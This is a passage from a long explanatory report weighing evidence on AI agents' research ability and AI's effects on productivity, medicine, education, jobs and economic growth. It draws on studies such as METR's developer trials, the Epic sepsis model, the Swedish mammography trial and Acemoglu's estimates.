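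A weak harness could also have caused the failures. OpenClaw, the harness in both runs, had a bug that reset the agent 14 times in one run and five times in the other. Kirgis and colleagues therefore repeated the TabPFN task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, Codex. Most of the failures recurred, including the weak experiments and the lack of an original contribution. This agent used some real data, whereas the first had relied almost entirely on artificial changes. It also misjudged its budget, but in the opposite direction, spending the $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. The recurring failures and the success of a similar setup with the iPhone app make it unlikely that OpenClaw was the main cause.

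Other limits are more serious. Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The agents had to hand in a paper, so they couldn't report that they had found nothing worth publishing. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into superintelligence, and they disclose this. Nobody gave a human researcher the same six days and $3,000. Most researchers would probably also fail to write a NeurIPS paper in a week, though they would be less likely to stop early with half the money unspent.

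The models are also out of date. Kirgis and colleagues planned further runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5, and laboratories have released stronger models since. Although the study is good evidence that agents of mid-2026 could do the engineering for these two projects but not the research, it is weak evidence about the agents available in December.

### A research task with a clear score

Agents have also struggled with a research task that is easily scored by time, so open-endedness can't be the whole explanation for their trouble. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR used the speedrun in July to find the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and human researchers get the same improvement for their money. The agent is cheaper only below that budget.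 METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six models, each with up to $10,000 per run, had horizons between $0 and $3,300. The best, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%.

The models started from a record that volunteers had already improved dozens of times, so few easy gains were left. The project's maintainer thought about 70% of the models' ideas were usable, but many weren't very original. An agent can use a clear score to detect a failed idea, but it still has to come up with a better one. The Decoder notes that the newest models could change this.

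### Delegated work inside OpenAI

In both the speedrun test and the shadow evaluations, the evaluators chose the tasks. OpenAI's November 2026 report, *Research acceleration*, has figures on work that the company's own staff gave to agents.

| Kind of task | Estimated success without help |
|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | 46% in October, up from 23% in March |
| Four to eight hours of human work | 35% in October, up from 13% in March |
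| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for the systems that serve models to users | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analytical tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure. It also notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person a long time to correct.

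These figures come from real work, which makes them more relevant to claims about automated research than any benchmark. But the tasks change from month to month, a weakness that benchmarks avoid. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) relays the company's warning that part of the gain may reflect which tasks researchers choose to delegate. If staff learned by October to keep the tasks that agents would probably fail, the success rate would rise even with the same model. If people instead gave agents harder work as they came to trust them, the figures would understate the agents' progress.

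Researchers who worked on the main training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, also credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, and one credited it with key insights. Others complained that agents still lacked "research taste". OpenAI has an interest in appearing to be ahead, but it probably wouldn't have published the 25% figure if it only wanted to impress.

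### Reading results that seem to conflict

METR's 27-hour time horizon and OpenAI's 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours look incompatible. Naam cites such gaps to argue that time-horizon charts badly mislead people about real work. He calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. By his calculation, extending METR's trend gives times 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google figure. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools.

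Those ratios compare real work with an extrapolation. METR's published figure for 80% success is 4 hours, which is 15 times the OpenAI figure, though METR's is for a different company's model. The gap is smaller still at 50% success, which OpenAI's agents probably reach at a little under three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours.

Much of that tenfold gap may come from differences in how well the people used for comparison know the work. METR times skilled people who are new to the task, and Naam notes that an expert in the field could be up to ten times as fast. OpenAI's estimates are for tasks its own researchers would otherwise do, often in code they know well. The same job could therefore count as 27 hours for METR and three for OpenAI.

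The buildup of mistakes over time can't explain why OpenAI's agents also fail so often at short tasks. If mistakes came at a constant rate, an agent that succeeds at 46% of three-hour tasks would succeed at about 21% of six-hour tasks and 93% of 16-minute ones. The actual figures are about 35% for six-hour tasks and, by Naam's estimate, 80% for 16-minute ones. So task length matters less at OpenAI than a constant rate would predict, and something that affects even short tasks matters more. Likely causes are unclear instructions, missing background and unreliable tools, most of which benchmark designers deliberately remove.

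Before deciding that two results contradict each other, it helps to write down what each one left to the agent.

| Result | What the agent had to decide | Who or what judged it |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 27 hours | How to reach a stated goal | Mostly automatic scoring |
| OpenAI's 46% | How to do what a colleague asked, from a possibly vague request | OpenAI's estimate of whether the agent succeeded unaided |
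| NanoGPT speedrun | Which ideas to try for faster training | Training time, compared with the cost of human gains |
| Shadow evaluations | What would answer the question, how to test it and when to stop | Authors of the original papers |

An agent can do well in the first row and badly in the last without contradiction. The tests also didn't all use the same models, and models are improving so quickly that a three-month gap between two tests can affect the results as much as the difference between the tasks.

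A claim OpenAI made in September shows how to use the table. In *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report with the same main title, the company announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. "Well-defined" and "under human direction" limit the claim to the first two rows, so the shadow evaluations don't refute it. The claim's weak point is the word "can", because OpenAI gave no success rate. In October, its agents still failed at about two-thirds of delegated tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. They may well complete some tasks that would take days, but a manager deciding whether to rely on them would need to know how many.

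## From what a model can do to what people and organisations get from it

What a firm gains from an AI agent depends on how often the agent succeeds, which tasks people hand over, how long they spend checking the results, and whether the rest of the firm can keep up. *AI as Normal Technology*, which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published through the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, argues that because of obstacles like these, AI's large economic and social effects will take decades to unfold. The essay compares AI to electricity and the internet, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. It claims that benefits arrive only after four stages, each with its own speed limits. Narayanan sets out the stages in slides for a World Bank talk on the essay.

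| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Product development | An AI code editor | Studies of how much users gain | Making a capable model reliable enough to sell |
| Early use | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning to use it well, and safety |
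| Adaptation | Highly personalised services | Economic statistics | Reorganising firms, changing laws and habits |

The third column is useful even to a reader who rejects the forecast, because it shows which evidence fits which claim. A benchmark score is evidence for the claim in the first row, and a count of users is evidence for the claim in the third. Two measures of use can also differ widely. According to Narayanan's slides, 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but it assisted with only 0.5–3.5% of all work hours.

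### The sepsis tool

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a leading cause of death in American hospitals, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a medical records software company, released a tool that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Narayanan and Kapoor use this tool to show why AI should spread slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

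Epic's fact sheet put its sepsis prediction tool's accuracy at 76–83%. This is the chance that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't, so a coin toss would give 50%. University of Michigan researchers checked nearly 40,000 hospital stays, leaving out alerts that came after a clinician had already intervened, and got 63%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. In a later study, described in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the tool did no better than a coin toss when tested only on data from before patients received any treatment or tests.

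One reason is that the tool's inputs included antibiotics. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the score partly reflected what the doctor knew, much as Clever Hans's answers reflected what the questioner knew.

Epic released a new version in 2022 that fixes much of this. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. Its accuracy was between 82% and 92%, better than the old version's at every site. Accuracy was still 80–90% when they counted only scores from before clinicians had ordered antibiotics or the usual tests. The 63% figure is therefore out of date as evidence about the current tool.

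False alarms are still a problem. Of every 1,000 patients in the study at the University of Michigan, about 41 developed sepsis. If the hospital sets the alarm to catch 60% of them, the tool flags about 25 of the 41, along with about 163 patients who never develop sepsis. That means only 13% of the flagged patients have sepsis, compared with 26% at the best site. Hospitals can't copy each other's settings, because the score that catches 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. The study measured accuracy, so it doesn't show whether using the tool reduces deaths.

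### Electric factories

Electrification is the essay's main historical parallel. Electric light bulbs were on sale by 1879, and London and New York had generating stations by 1881. David (1990), an economic historian, notes that only 3% of American homes had electric lighting in 1899. He adds that an observer in 1900 could have seen dynamos "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Electric lighting and factory motors reached 50% adoption only in the 1920s, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, a newsletter essay on David's work.

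Factory layout caused the delay. According to History News Network, a steam-powered factory had several floors built around one huge engine, which drove every machine through belts running at the same speed. Replacing the engine with one large electric motor changed little. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then build on one floor and arrange machines in the order of the work. But it didn't pay to knock down a steam-age factory that still worked, so many owners waited until theirs wore out.

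IMF (2025) describes a similar delay for steam, whose gains came only after 1830. Firms had to move workers into factories to benefit from steam, and later had to reorganise their offices to benefit from computers.

The parallel is only partly convincing. An insurance company doesn't need a new building to use a chatbot, and it replaces software far more often than a mill owner replaced a mill, so the largest cause of the delay with electricity hardly applies. But companies still need to reorganise work. If AI drafts an insurer's letters in seconds but a supervisor still has to sign each one, customers wait nearly as long as before.

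### Fast chatbots and self-improving AI

Narayanan and Kapoor write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give hundreds of millions of people access overnight, but diffusion depends on how much they use it and for what. This is their reply to the most common objection, that AI is already spreading faster than any earlier technology. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but they point out that almost a year after it first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. A survey found that most American doctors use AI, but that includes transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

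The distinction is sound, but some of the evidence for it is out of date. The same guide reports that use of thinking models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. The obstacle was therefore mostly that users had to pick the model from a menu, and one product update removed it. The guide also emphasised ChatGPT's slow growth after its initial surge, from 100 million to 200 million users in a year, but by September 2026 OpenAI was reporting 1.2 billion weekly users.

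*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, raises the different objection that slow adoption is a fact about institutions and little evidence about the technology they are adopting. Electricity and computers gave people better tools to think and act with, but AI could do the thinking itself, so the history of electricity may be the wrong guide. The reply concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are "probably closer to right than wrong" if the question is whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what happens after the period their essay covers.

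AI might also remove its own bottlenecks. The essay claimed that turning models into products would still take a lot of hand-written code. *AI is Not Normal Technology* answers that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, wrote about 90% of its own code. This is a good reply for the second stage, where the obstacle was mostly programming.

Narayanan and Kapoor respond that, in the later stages, even AI that improves itself can't overcome external obstacles by improving its own design. American air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-20th-century technology although the harm from the delay is well known, and a cleverer program wouldn't by itself make the agencies agree on a replacement. Their argument is strong where the obstacle is a law or a disagreement, but weaker where it is a shortage of skilled people to plan and carry out a reorganisation, since a capable enough agent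 could do some of that work. In a footnote, they accept that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does come to improve itself.

The guide also acknowledges that many readers find the thesis "almost tautological". If "normal" only means that effects depend on deployment, no observation could refute it. But the forecast that those effects will take decades could prove wrong. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* describes one test that Narayanan accepted. He would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026.

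### How to read a field study

A field study measures what happens when people use AI in their real work, schooling or medical care. Field studies are the right evidence for the middle stages, but two sound studies can give opposite results. The answers to five questions usually explain the difference.

1. Did chance decide who got the AI? If the keenest workers choose to use it, they may do better because they are keen. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average.
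2. Who took part? A tool that helps beginners may slow down experts.
3. Which tool did they use, and when? A 2025 result is about 2025 models.
4. What did the researchers measure? Time saved, quality, exam marks and survival can all move in different directions.
5. How long did the study last? A month may be too short for people to learn the tool, or for a loss of skill to appear.

### Programmers who thought they were faster

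The best-known field study of AI at work comes from METR, the organisation behind the time horizon. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 experienced programmers list 246 tasks from their own software projects. They then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid the use of AI. When AI was allowed, most programmers used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

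The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but it had added 19%. A task that took 100 minutes without AI would take 119 minutes with it, and the programmer would think it had taken about 80.

The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. They knew the code far better than a newcomer would, so the AI had less to add. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The gap between the time programmers believed they saved and the measured effect is the more lasting result, because it undermines claims that rest only on users' reports of time saved.

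In August 2025, METR began repeating the experiment with newer agents, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). For the ten programmers who had taken part in the original, AI cut the time taken by an estimated 18%, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the 47 newcomers, the estimate was a 4% cut, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's time.

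Random assignment worked less well this time because AI had become too popular. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers admitted holding back tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One compared working the old way to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. Suppose AI halves the time for five of a programmer's ten tasks and makes no difference to the other five. If the programmer submits only the second five, the experiment will find no effect. Other programmers refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. METR thinks AI probably did speed these programmers up by early 2026, and that its estimates of the speedup are too low.

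*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that the programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. That fits METR's suspicion, since those are the tasks people were holding back.

The episode also bears on the argument about diffusion. AI at first slowed many of these programmers down, but within about a year they were refusing paid work if they could not use it. The third stage took only months here, though software may be unusual because its users can build their own tools and check the results by running the code.

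### From more code to more research

METR has since tried cheaper methods. Its *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model to analyse 5,305 records of work that seven METR staff had done with Claude Code, and to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. The staff appeared to be 1.5 to 13 times as fast, but METR treats this as a soft upper limit on their real gain because people ask agents to do many things that they would otherwise have skipped.

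The same problem affects surveys. A researcher who uses AI to build a chart in an hour instead of two days has worked many times faster, but the chart may hardly matter. METR (2026) therefore asked 349 technical workers about the value of their work as well as their speed. The median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR was able to examine public work by two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond.

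Companies prefer to count output. At Anthropic, the amount of code per contributor rose eightfold, and METR (2026) worked out in July how to convert such a figure into a gain for research as a whole. The calculation uses two equations:

U = [βg^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1)) and M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

M is the increase in code, here eightfold, and U is the gain in research. β is the share of their time that researchers spent on coding before AI, g is how much faster AI makes each hour of coding, and σ measures how easily extra code can replace other work, such as deciding what to study. When σ is 1, the equations reduce to U = 8^β. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, the gain is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The gain is 2.7 when σ is 0.5 and 2.9 when σ is 2, so it changes little with σ, which is the hardest of these quantities to measure.

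The gain depends on β. If coding took only a quarter of the time, the gain with σ at 1 would be about 1.7 times. The calculation also assumes that eight times as much code means eight times as much useful code, which is doubtful because agents can write long programs where short ones would do. Even on that generous assumption, "eight times as much code" means a gain of two or three times for a typical researcher.

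### Three AI tutors

Three trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 had different results. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* found a clear gain, Oreopoulos and Low's *One Click Away* found almost no difference, and *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* by Liu and colleagues found a loss.

| Trial | Who used what | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | School pupils in Sierra Leone used Google's Gemini tutor for eight weeks in lessons led by teachers | Maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations |
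| Oreopoulos and Low | 18 middle schools in Tennessee used Khan Academy, a set of online lessons, with an AI tutor | Small gains, much like those from Khan Academy without the tutor |
| Liu and colleagues | Students of 30 instructors at an American university had a tutor built into their course | Final grades fell by 0.37 standard deviations compared with other sections of the same course |

If marks follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.26 standard deviations moves a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th, and a loss of 0.37 moves a student from the 50th to about the 36th. Both are large effects for a change in teaching.

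The Tennessee result is weak evidence of how well the tutor teaches, because the pupils seldom used it. If a tenth of pupils use a tutor and each gains 0.3 standard deviations, the average across the school rises by only 0.03. The 0.03 is still the relevant number for a school deciding what to buy, because its pupils will be just as reluctant to use the tutor.

In Sierra Leone, teachers ran the sessions, which may be why pupils used the tutor enough to benefit. The strongest pupils gained most, so the tutor could widen gaps within a class. Google was also testing its own product in that trial. The university students may have let the tutor do work they needed to practise, but a fall in grades alone can't show that. The trials differ in age group, tool, supervision and outcome, so a reader can't tell which difference mattered. Together, the results refute any general claim that AI tutors work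 or that they don't.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The Swedish mammography trial is much stronger evidence because it was large and measured something that matters to patients. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report on 105,934 women randomly assigned to one of two kinds of screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every scan. In the other kind, an AI system sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and marked suspicious areas for them.

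| Outcome | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The first row is a real improvement, as chance alone would produce so large a difference only about 3% of the time. Radiologists also did 44% fewer readings, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

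The trial does not fully support that headline. The third row shows 12% fewer cancers between screenings, but the interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial's purpose was to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse, and the interval's upper end of 18% is just inside that limit. So hospitals can cut the radiologists' work by almost half without a large increase in missed cancers. It is still unknown whether they would also prevent aggressive cancers.

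As its first author told ecancer, the trial doesn't support replacing radiologists, because at least one radiologist read each scan. It used one AI system and one type of scanner in one country, with fairly experienced radiologists.

### What has happened to jobs

In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton advised people to stop training as radiologists, saying AI would obviously outperform them within five years. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than it did in 2016. Narayanan thinks the mistake was to treat a job as a bundle of tasks that machines can take over one by one. But a single hospital group is weak evidence about a whole profession, and radiology is only one job. Two larger studies of many occupations were published in 2025, and their findings seem to conflict.

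In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of pay and hours. They found that chatbots had no significant effect on pay or hours in any of the occupations two years after ChatGPT's release, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. Workers who used chatbots reported saving about 3% of their time, a little over an hour a week.

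In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them.

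Both results can be true. The Danish study mainly measures the pay and hours of people who already had jobs, whereas the American one shows fewer young people getting or keeping jobs. If one worker in ten is under 26, a 13% fall in their employment lowers total employment by only 1.3%, which could easily be missed in an average. Denmark and the United States also have different labour markets.

Neither study assigned AI at random. The American decline began when interest rates were rising and technology firms were cutting back after the pandemic, which would hit junior programmers hardest even without AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the pattern remains when they compare workers within the same firm or leave out technology firms. This makes interest rates a less likely explanation but doesn't rule them out, because chatbots in late 2022 were too weak to replace many people. A sceptic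 can fairly say that these studies show no general loss of jobs, but neither covers the period since agents became able to do hours of work unaided, so they can't show that the losses will stay small.

### Worked example: a century of medicine in ten years

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI could compress the progress biologists would have made in 50 to 100 years into five to ten. That period begins once there is "powerful AI", which he describes as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. This would be a tenfold speedup. A new treatment has to pass through four stages before it counts towards that progress.

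| Stage | What AI could shorten | What is harder to shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Choosing targets, designing molecules, planning experiments | Growing cells and animals, and collecting new data |
| Trials | Finding suitable patients, dropping poor drugs early | Waiting to see whether patients stay well |
| Approval | Preparing and checking the application | Deciding how much risk is acceptable |
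| Delivery | Planning production and appointments | Building factories, training staff, finding the money |

Suppose a drug takes four years to discover, six to test, one to approve and three to reach most patients, or 14 years in all. If AI makes discovery ten times as fast, the total falls to 10.4 years, a speedup of about 1.3. If trials also take half as long, it falls to 7.4 years, a speedup of about 1.9. A tenfold speedup of the whole process would mean completing all four stages in about 17 months.

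But this calculation, which critics often stop at, covers one drug, while Amodei's claim is about progress as a whole. Hospitals can test many drugs at once. If laboratories send ten times as many good drugs into trials each year, ten times as many can come out each year after the first wave, even though each still takes a decade. Money, hospitals and volunteers then limit the number of trials, but better drugs would ease those limits. About 10% of drugs that enter human trials succeed, so if AI raised that to 40%, the same trials would yield four times as many treatments. Trials of very effective drugs can also be smaller, since doubling a drug's effect cuts the number of patients needed to about a quarter. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs work only slightly, and he points to the speed of the Covid vaccines.

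Waiting for results is harder to avoid. The Swedish trial enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its main result in January 2026, partly because the researchers had to wait two years to see which women developed cancer after a clear scan. Better software would not have shortened those two years. Regulators could rely on earlier signs instead, such as this trial's encouraging interim analysis of the first 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises that analysis, which showed 6.1 cancers found per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. But finding more cancers at screening did not lead to a clear fall in cancers afterwards, so a regulator would have been wrong to treat the interim result as proof of such a fall. Kapoor and colleagues suggest using computer simulations to speed up testing, but for now these are limited by what is known about the underlying biology. This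 is one reason why faster discovery might speed up trials later.

Improvements can be slow to reach users even when they involve only software. Epic released a better sepsis tool in 2022, but by August 2025, 95 health organisations were using it while more than 100 still used the old one.

If AI becomes as capable as Amodei assumes, a tenfold increase in biological discoveries is plausible, but a tenfold increase in what patients receive within the same five to ten years is much less likely. That would also require far more trials, regulators willing to accept earlier evidence, and health systems that adopt new treatments faster than American hospitals replaced a faulty alarm. One could check the prediction by counting the new treatments that reduce deaths or serious illness in large trials each year, and how many patients who need them get them within five years.

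## How to estimate effects on the whole economy

An AI tool can halve the time programming takes and still add little to national income, because programming is a small part of what a country produces. A reader can check most forecasts about the whole economy with three short calculations: how much AI saves on the work it affects, how much the remaining work limits the total gain, and how much growth comes from building AI rather than using it.

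### The share of tasks times the saving

The economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known low estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He expected AI to raise total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique of the paper, puts this at about 0.06% a year and notes that many other economists forecast immense effects. Acemoglu's estimate has four inputs.

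| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | Ratings of what language models could do in 2023 |
| Part of those tasks worth automating within ten years | 23% | A study of the cost of computer vision |
| Saving in labour on those tasks | 27% | The average of two experiments with early chatbots |
| Labour's share of the tasks' total cost | 53.5% | Industry data |

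About 4.6% of all tasks are both exposed to AI and worth automating (19.9% × 23%). AI saves an average of about 14.4% of the cost of these tasks (27% × 53.5%). Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a saving of 0.66% of total production costs. If an economy spends $100 on production, $4.60 goes on the affected tasks, and AI saves 66 cents of that. Other inputs give very different answers.

| Scenario | Tasks affected | Saving | Total saving after ten years |
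|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| Half of the exposed tasks are worth automating | 10% | 14.4% | 1.4% |
| The same, with twice the saving | 10% | 28.8% | 2.9% |
| AI halves the cost of a third of all tasks | 33% | 50% | 17% |

In the last scenario, the same resources would produce about 20% more after ten years. That would add roughly 1.8 percentage points a year to American growth, which has averaged about 2% for 150 years.

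The 23% is the most outdated figure. It is based on the cost of computer vision around the start of 2024, but Acemoglu applied it to all AI for a decade. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, cites an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year, so many tasks that were too expensive to automate in 2024 are probably worth automating now. The 27% is also out of date, because it averages a 40% saving on short writing tasks and a 14% gain in customer support, both measured before agents could do hours of work. The labour share is still about right. The official figure for American business was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026).

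Better models don't guarantee bigger savings, though. AI slowed experienced programmers in METR's first trial, and Acemoglu cut his estimate to 0.53% because the early experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn. His calculation also leaves out new products and faster science, which could matter more than any of the four inputs. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) combines his method with an adoption timetable based on earlier technologies, and warns that new data could change its results significantly.

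### The bottleneck formula

Suppose a project takes 100 hours and AI does half of the work ten times as fast. That half now takes 5 hours and the rest still takes 50, so the project takes 55 hours and the overall speed-up is 100/55, or about 1.8. The general formula, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law, is:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Here s is the share of the work that becomes k times faster. The other 50 hours remain however large k gets, so the speed-up in this example can never exceed 2.

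| Share of work affected | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

If AI does half of the work ten times faster, the work as a whole gets done 1.8 times faster. Making AI another ten times faster raises that overall speed-up only to 2.0, while extending it to 95% of the work at the original speed raises it to 6.9. So we learn little about the overall speed-up from a report that AI does some task 100 times faster unless we know how much of the work that task represents.

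In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls the slow steps "weak links". A desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP (gross domestic product, the value of everything a country produces in a year). If software became free and unlimited, and nothing else changed, the country would be only about 2% richer.

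Acemoglu's estimate uses nearly the same calculation, with s at 4.6% and k at about 1.17, since a saving of 14.4% means getting 1.17 times as much for the same money. He therefore disagrees with more optimistic forecasters mostly about the inputs. When we apply the formula to a whole economy, we also assume that people move from the faster work to the slower work. If they lose their jobs and find no others, output may hardly rise.

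The formula's main weakness is that it treats s as fixed. AI may make some of a firm's slow steps unnecessary, and later systems may take over steps that today's can't do.

### Building AI and using it

Building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody ever uses it. American companies now spend roughly $840 billion a year on data centres and their equipment, or about 2.5% of GDP, according to *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026). Jason Furman, who was President Obama's chief economist, estimated in November how much this spending has changed the economy.

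By the third quarter of 2026, the extra spending above the 2015 to 2022 trend had reached 1.3% of GDP. Furman assumes that 75% of it goes on imports. An imported server that costs $30,000 adds $30,000 to investment, but statisticians subtract $30,000 for the import, so GDP doesn't change. The remaining quarter of the extra spending adds about 0.3% to GDP. Furman also ran the extra spending through the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy, which allows for higher interest rates, and again got about 0.3%. Adding the rise in share prices, which encourages people to spend, brought the total to about 0.6%.

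Much larger figures circulated earlier in the year. The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* (2026) reports estimates that AI investment accounted for 92%, 39% or almost none of American growth in 2025. Much of the disagreement is about how to count imports. These figures are also shares of one year's growth, while Furman's 0.3% built up over more than two years. Spread evenly, Furman's figure is about 0.13 percentage points a year, or roughly a fifteenth of growth at the usual 2%. Estimates also depend on which categories are counted. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, also from the Federal Reserve, include software and find a meaningful contribution from 2025 to early 2026, though it varies a lot from quarter to quarter.

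None of these figures measures what people gain by using AI. Furman leaves those gains out and describes the signs of them as "debatable and not large". So neither the investment boom nor the 0.3% can prove whether AI makes workers more productive.

### The productivity figures in late 2026

Gains from using AI should eventually show up in labour productivity, which is output per hour worked. In the third quarter of 2026, American labour productivity rose at an annual rate of 3.6%. That rate is about 0.9% growth over three months scaled up to a year, so the change from a year earlier is more informative. It was 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). The table adds figures for earlier periods from The Tribune, from the University of Chicago economist Syverson (2026), and from Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna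 związana z płacami* (2026), a Polish report on the same official release.

| Period | Productivity growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1995–2004 | Nearly 3.0% |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5% |
| Since late 2019 | 2.2% |
| 2024 | 3.2% |
| 2025 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

The rise from 1.5% to 2.2% is large. Syverson calculates that if it lasted ten years, income per person would be 7% higher than otherwise. If AI had caused the whole rise, its effect would have exceeded Acemoglu's ten-year total in about one year.

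The timing makes it unlikely that AI caused the faster growth. Syverson dates that growth from mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, when investment in AI was still small. New businesses and job changes had also surged during the pandemic. Carollo and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to causes that predate generative AI. Growth has slowed since 2024, while the use of AI has spread. This doesn't prove AI has no effect, because other influences may have weakened at the same time.

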